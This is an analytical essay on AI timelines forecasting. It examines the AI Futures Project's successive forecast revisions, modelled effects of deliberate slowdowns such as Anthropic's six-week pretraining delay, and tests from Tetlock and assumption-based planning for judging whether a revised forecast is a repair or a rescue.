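Some of the omissions are deliberate. The three-input uplift model is meant to be simple, and its authors use the larger model alongside it. The August 2026 forecasts are explicitly conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, so they apply only to that case. But people who repeat the date can easily drop the condition, turning "a median of November 2027 if nobody slows down" into "November 2027".

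### What a deliberate slowdown would change

By the end of November 2026, the condition was no longer a formality, because Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and denied that an incident had prompted the delay.

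The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can keep running experiments with the models they already have, and the delayed model can use whatever they discover. The main loss is that the company goes six weeks without the newer model.

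Losing two or three days out of 42 amounts to doing research about 6% more slowly for six weeks. If the new model would have made research 25% faster than the old one, the loss would be more than eight days. The estimate therefore depends on how much each new model helps with research. METR's November figures suggested that the AI Futures Model's estimate of that help had been too conservative. Lifland and his colleagues also think two to three days is slightly too low.

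Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can eliminate much of a company's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the technology arrives. The estimate covers only the postponed training run. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could slow it further.

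Repeated delays have a larger effect. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one, and committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to see how far this would postpone superintelligence. In Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the proposal is to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The estimates are:

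| Slowdown | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
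| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year to the intelligence explosion |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still fairly small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results agree reasonably well with Lifland's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement mainly shows that different people can run it and get similar answers.

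These calculations estimate how long an interruption would delay events along the expected path. They do not include a competitor that speeds up in response, or a public that gets used to slowdowns and demands a longer one. Larsen and Dean want the year gained by their cap to be used to negotiate a more durable agreement. If that worked, the cap would lead to a delay much longer than a year, through an agreement that the estimate does not include.

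### Probabilities and plans

To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a forecaster needs the probability of the condition:

P(by a date) = P(full speed) × P(by that date at full speed) + P(slowdown) × P(by that date with a slowdown)

Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 if development continued at full speed. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and a slowdown would reduce the chance of an Automated Coder by that date to 10%. The overall chance is then 38% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%), so the median moves later than November 2027. The calculation is simple, but no scenario includes the probability of a slowdown that it requires.

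The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its five scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. The scenarios would have been a poor basis for probabilities anyway, because the team left out worlds in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale harm. It said it left them out because misuse mattered more for policy, not because they were unlikely. The five published scenarios therefore do not have a 20% chance each, and together they may not cover most of what could happen.

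Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario answers nine independent yes-or-no questions, and the likelier answer to each has a 70% chance, the most likely of the 512 combinations has only about a 4% chance. A reader who has just spent half an hour on a vivid account of one combination will probably guess much higher.

Sarma and colleagues think planners don't need precise probabilities. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, and the review recommends choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. This helps planners decide what to prepare for, but is less useful for deciding how much to spend. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss, it is worth buying only if the chance of the loss is above 5%, and a scenario described as plausible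 could be above or below that threshold.

Another RAND method, *assumption-based planning*, starts from the plan instead of the future. James Dewar and his colleagues developed it for the US Army and published a guide in 1993. Planners ask what they must believe for each action in a plan to make sense, which reveals unwritten assumptions. They then look for assumptions that are *load-bearing* (the plan would have to change if they failed) and also *vulnerable* (plausible events could make them fail within the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they choose signposts that would warn of failure, shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it.

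An agency might plan to have its AI inspectors trained by the end of 2029 because Lifland's median for an Automated Coder is January 2030. Working back from the training date, a reviewer would find a load-bearing assumption that nobody will need the inspectors sooner. That assumption is vulnerable, since Lifland gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by June 2027. The agency could hedge by training a small group immediately. It could also watch for two signposts that Sarma and colleagues suggest as reasons to revise longer timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

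The same questions apply to forecasts. In the time-horizon extension, the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last was load-bearing. The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores in the other method was not, because the simulation never used it. Dewar's method can identify load-bearing assumptions without probabilities, but someone must be willing to doubt each assumption, and the people who built a model are often the least able to do that.

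This is the practical reason for the independent stress-testing that Sarma and colleagues recommend, which would include transparent sensitivity analyses and systematic comparisons of predictions with outcomes. The testers should be independent of the organisations whose futures they are predicting, and they should come from several kinds of institution so that the work continues if one loses interest or funding. Critics such as titotal gave the AI 2027 timelines model some of this scrutiny, but only informally, and its own developers did most of the checking of its predictions against events.

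Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Kokotajlo and Cotra were among those who gave feedback on the RAND review. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its draft, directed by human researchers who checked the facts. Outsiders also need data that only the companies have. Sarma and colleagues want the leading laboratories to adopt a standard measure of how far AI has automated their research, but expect each to hesitate to go first, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

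## How forecasters respond when a check fails

Because there are so few independent testers, forecasters usually decide for themselves how to respond when their forecast fails a check. They can *repair* the forecast by correcting the fault and accepting whatever date results, or *rescue* it by changing something else to keep the old conclusion. Outsiders often can't tell which they did, because both produce a revised model and a new date. Outsiders can try to tell with the AI Futures Project, because it has published forecasts often and shared much of its reasoning.

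### The record of revisions

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its prediction. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that most of the newspapers had compared its old mode, 2027, with a new median or with the output of a new model at median settings. Such a comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind, because the median of this kind of forecast is usually later than the mode.

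Mixing milestones causes similar confusion. An Automated Coder (AC) is somewhat easier to build than the Superhuman Coder (SC) of April 2025, while a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to choose experiments as well as code them. The table separates these milestones, and also separates the model's median from the forecaster's all-things-considered view. The entries from December 2025 onwards come from the AI Futures Project's announcement of its new model, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* and Lifland and colleagues.

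| Date | Milestone | Forecaster | Model's median | All things considered | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2027 or 2028, depending on the method | 2030 | The model might be confused or incomplete, and other methods gave later dates |
| Late 2025 | SC | Lifland | November 2029, corrected from August 2027 | not given | Faults found by critics |
| December 2025 | SC | Lifland | 2032 | not given | A new model, in which AI helps research less before an SC |
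| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | late 2030 | mid-2032 | Unknown errors and a possible shortage of data |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | 2029 | late 2029 | He trusted the model over his intuition |
| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | not given | mid-2030 | METR's time horizons were doubling faster |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | not given | mid-2028 | The same, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him |
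| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | not given | January 2030 | New anchors, with an allowance for errors and data |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | about December 2027 | November 2027 | Three anchors agreed, and events were at 75% of AI 2027's pace |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | not given | January 2029 | His first forecast; the model seemed too confident |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors | February 2027, after filtering | 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

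The change of milestone in December 2025 made the delay look smaller than it was. Lifland's final view moved from 2030 to mid-2032, but the mid-2032 date is for an easier milestone. The project also published new SC dates, so a careful reader could correct for this.

After that, between December and August, Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved earlier by about two years and Lifland's by two and a half. The April changes were based mostly on measurements. METR had revised its task set and tested new models, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people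 do expect one must be some evidence for it. They acknowledged that this evidence is weak, because many other researchers expect an AC later.

The largest single change came last, when Lifland and Kokotajlo both came to expect a SAR in 2027, twelve weeks after their August forecasts. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

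### Six kinds of response

The simplest response to a failed check is to fix the error. The AI Futures Project had advertised a bounty for criticism, and it paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. It revised its model to address their points and a few small ones of its own. With Lifland's inputs, the revisions moved the median for an SC in the time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting the interpolation bug accounts for nine months of the 27-month shift in the median.

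With every input at its median, the new model of December 2025 forecast an SC in December 2031, whereas the old model had forecast January 2027 on superexponential growth. The project attributes about two of the five years to weaker AI speedups before an SC, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to treating the computing power used in experiments as an input, and one to revised parameters. Only 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the delay came from rethinking the model, and much of that rethinking was possible in April 2025.

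A milder response is to add uncertainty to an input that used to be fixed. In April 2025, d was exactly 0.9 in every superexponential draw. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described a wide spread of values, some as high as 0.99. Twenty doublings shorten the doubling time by 88% at 0.9 but by only 18% at 0.99, so a draw at 0.99 counts as superexponential but gives nearly the same date as an exponential.

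Forecasters can also keep the disputed assumption and argue for it better. Lifland told AXRP that he originally gave superexponential growth 45%. He thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little empirical support and saw that other people disagreed, so he gave both curves similar weight. After titotal attacked the assumption, Lifland worked out the arguments about unlimited horizons and transferable skills more fully and concluded that 45% had been too low. He has since doubled the weight on superexponential growth, the most criticised assumption in the model, to about 90%, although the wide spread of d means that part of that 90% lies close to an exponential.

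Adding a second anchor makes a forecast less dependent on the first, which may be misleading. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. He did not know whether an AC would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift if someone had measured it every six months, and he was also interested in revenue. The project added coding uplift and revenue as anchors in August 2026. Kokotajlo had proposed them before anyone could have known what date the uplift data would give.

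Some forecasters keep the model as it is and change their final forecast. In December 2025 Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032, chiefly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when he chose 2030 for an SC although the model's output was December 2028, and he thought that adjustment had turned out well. The record supports him, since the time-horizon extension gave November 2029 after the critics' points were incorporated, close to the 2030 he had chosen.

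Halstead made such an adjustment in August 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would get about the same numbers by assigning a 10 to 15% chance to a world in which no AC arrives by either date and trusting the model otherwise. This is a crude way to add a path that the equations lack. It is better than leaving the path out, but it doesn't specify what would happen on it.

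Titotal declined to forecast, writing that an alternative model would probably be just as shaky and that precise dates would only make people overconfident. Titotal entered the project's scenario contest with a story called "Slopworld", but specified that it was not a forecast.

### Acting on a flawed model

Titotal and Lifland also disagree about what readers should do with such a model. Titotal, a physicist, argued that a model should have strong conceptual reasons behind it or fit the data well before anyone bases decisions on it, and thought the April 2025 model did neither. Titotal advised people to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would be disastrous if their beliefs were badly wrong.

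Lifland replied that choices already imply a timeline. Someone who goes to law school accepts a large cost now for benefits over a whole career. They might put the chance of AGI during the degree at, say, 10% and go anyway. Refusing to think about AGI amounts to assuming that it is far away, while refusing to make any such commitment amounts to assuming that it might be close.

He added that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on, because it can describe views that lead to different plans. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree is 0.3%, and the student can ignore it. If uncertainty means giving some weight to what executives at AI companies expect, the chance is far higher.

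Whether an error in the model matters depends on the decision. Suppose a degree costs C and is worth B if AGI does not arrive first, and worth nothing if it does. With p as the chance that AGI arrives first, the degree pays off if

p < 1 − C ÷ B

If the benefit is four times the cost, the limit is 75%, and a student should enrol whether the chance is 55% or 30%. If the benefit is only twice the cost, the limit is 50%, and the student should enrol at 30% but not at 55%, so correcting the model's faults would reverse the decision. (The model's 55% and 30% were for an SC by the end of 2027, but the arithmetic is the same.) Titotal's advice best suits the second student, whose decision depends on an estimate that changed by 25 percentage points within months. But as Lifland points out, the student can't follow that advice without some idea of how far p might range.

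The two positions are closer than they sound. The project also recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and thinks such plans have to account for the possibility of a short timeline. They still disagree about whether an unvalidated model is better than no model. The project says the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland finds his explicit models far better than his earlier, more intuitive estimates.

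The evidence for this is mixed. Kokotajlo's best-known success, a 2021 essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*, was almost entirely intuitive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* found its account of later years basically reasonable, apart from mistakes such as placing US chip export restrictions in 2024 when they came in 2022. In December 2025 he felt, contrary to the new model, that events would follow AI 2027 with a delay of a year or two, but he suspected his intuition was wrong and mostly deferred to the model. By November 2026, METR's report had given him reason to regret deferring.

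The project also compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which armed forces use even though nobody can predict a war precisely. The comparison suits the AI 2027 scenario better than the timelines model. A war game can expose a weak plan even if the war never happens, but the model's 55% estimate for an SC is useful to a planner only if it is roughly right.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

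The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Bayes' rule then gives the change in confidence that the outcome should cause:

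odds after = odds before × (chance of the outcome on their view ÷ chance on the rival view)

An expert might be 80% sure of her own view, which is odds of 4 to 1, and think a coup has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If the coup happens, her odds should fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. Tetlock found that experts were fairly willing to raise their confidence after a success, but after a failure they lowered it much less than their own earlier answers required. They also tended to remember having given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

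The experts used a few defences to explain their failed forecasts. Some said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the event had almost happened, or would still happen later. They might also call the outcome a fluke, say that politics is too unpredictable for the failure to mean much, or argue that they had made the right mistake because the opposite one would have been worse.

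Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock was suspicious of them because people used them selectively. Experts who had been wrong found them convincing, while those who had been right rarely said that their own forecast had almost failed.

The AI Futures Project has made arguments similar to several of these defences. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the same events were coming but would take a year or two longer, which is the defence that the forecast was wrong only about timing. The project's statements that AI progress is inherently hard to predict, and that errors of this size are normal, resemble the appeal to unpredictability. To support the claim that such errors are normal, it cites what it considers other people's errors. For example, Kokotajlo thought an OpenAI forecaster was far off in estimating that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing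 power than running GPT-4. Those errors show that the field is difficult, but they don't make the April 2025 model any better. The project also writes that people should not be confident that AGI is far off, because they might be caught off guard, which comes close to defending its early dates as the right mistake.

In another case, the project's August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model, though they could have called the result a fluke or pointed out how uncertain METR's figure was.

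Records from the time support the claim that 2027 was only ever the most likely year, not the median. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo announced that his AGI median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's announcement of AI 2027 was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland told AXRP that the team kept the scenario's dates because moving them by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

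### Telling a repair from a rescue

Tetlock's findings suggest checking whether someone with no stake in the date would accept the reason for a change, whether the forecaster revises in both directions, and whether the revised forecast includes new predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The corrections to the April 2025 model are the most independent of the date they produced. The interpolation formula gave absurd speeds for the past, which was reason to replace it regardless of the effect on the date, and the corrected date fit the title of AI 2027 much less well. The original model's independence is more doubtful. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast came late in the writing of AI 2027 and mainly explained the team's reasoning, rather than determining when events happened in the story. Forecasters explaining a date they have already chosen are under obvious pressure to build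 a model that agrees with it.

However, early versions of the model did change forecasters' minds, in opposite directions. They gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and in December 2024 he moved his AGI median from 2035 to 2032. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. If the model had merely rationalised the scenario's date, we would not expect it to have moved Kokotajlo away from that date.

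The group's medians for AGI, by which it means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, give a longer record of direction:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
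| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half. Both have now revised their forecasts later and then earlier within a year, publishing their reasons each time, and neither has favored evidence for one direction over the other.

But a record can also show that a forecaster updates too slowly. A forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it immediately, so revisions to the probability of AGI by a fixed year should be unpredictable. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was underreacting. (A run of later dates is less suspicious. Someone who always gives AGI a 13% chance per year has a median five years away, which moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI.) Kokotajlo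 openly broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected to shorten his own within a few months, but left his median unchanged.

Thezvi's complaint that METR's report should not have surprised anyone is of the same kind. Thezvi also asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph. Thezvi thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

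Revising a forecast in both directions is also weaker evidence of good judgement when many other forecasters are doing the same. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how many experts lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them again. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. The project's revisions show that it responds to evidence, but it may also be responding to the mood of its field.

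Kokotajlo did well on new predictions in December 2025, when he listed what would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought the benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two. By April, time horizons were still growing at the fast pace, Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year, and he had shortened his timeline as he said he would. The timing defence also passes the test of new predictions, because the project measured how far events were behind the scenario and used the result to set a new date. Later events can therefore show that the scenario was wrong about more than timing.

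The claim that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility does much worse. The project defended it when the model gave about a 55% chance, and again when the model gave about 30%. The December 2025 model gave a 9% chance of an SC before the old model's median date. The project never said how low the chance would have to fall before 2027 stopped being plausible, so almost no correction could rule the claim out.

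Superexponential growth is the hardest case to judge. The group's dates were getting later when it raised the weight on this assumption, so it was not keeping the assumption to protect an early date. Kokotajlo also turned down some convenient evidence, which people trying to rescue an idea don't usually do. He noted that METR's trend had sped up, but doubted that this supported superexponential growth, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to grow superexponentially had sped up too. He thought companies had probably scaled up reinforcement learning rapidly and would soon have to slow down.

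On the other hand, Lifland says that his belief hardly depends on past data, and future data may not test it either. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have stopped measuring horizons because long tasks are so expensive to build, and that nobody would then know whether horizons were rising sharply. Lifland mentioned one sign to look for. If AI is becoming better at long projects in general, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, so β in METR's formula should shrink. He conceded that this did not seem to be happening yet. A forecast of when β should start to shrink, and by how much, would give the assumption a test it could fail. Until somebody makes one, the change rests on an honest argument for an untested belief, and it is too early to call it either a repair or a rescue.

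The allowance for unknown errors passed its one clear test in 2025 but did badly in 2026. In August, Lifland gave nearly the same reasons as in December for predicting a later AC than the model did. He had assumed that undiscovered mistakes mostly make a timelines model too fast. If his November view is right and a SAR arrives in 2027, the model was too slow and his allowance made the forecast worse. One way to allow for unknown errors without assuming their direction is to widen the forecast on both sides, as Kokotajlo did in December when he kept his median but gave more weight to both 2026 and the decades after 2050.

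The response to METR's report raises the question of how much a forecaster should trust a model after it has failed. Suppose someone thought in August that the AI Futures Model was three times as likely to be roughly right as a faster alternative. The model gave the observed speedup at most a 4% chance. If the alternative gave it 30%, Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 3:1 to at most 0.4:1, so confidence in the model should fall from 75% to at most 29%. Filtering the model's runs changes only the inputs and leaves confidence in its structure untouched. Lifland and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing the filtered model with simpler ones and publishing their suspicions about its equations.

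Forecasters also have to deal with evidence that points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Both Naam and METR could be right, because Naam's figures are about the length of individual tasks and METR's are about the overall pace of progress at a different company. Still, a forecaster who moved their forecast by three years because of METR's report should be willing to move it part of the way back if data like Naam's accumulate.

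The November forecast can at least be checked soon, since 2027 ends in thirteen months. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which could become an excuse if it fails, because Anthropic has already begun to delay its training runs. Until August, the project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming that there would be none. The condition is reasonable, but it corresponds to the first of Tetlock's defences, that the circumstances the forecast assumed never arose. According to the project's own modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period delay progress by only a few weeks in total, so if there is no SAR by the end of 2027 and companies have done nothing more drastic than that, the forecast will have been wrong.
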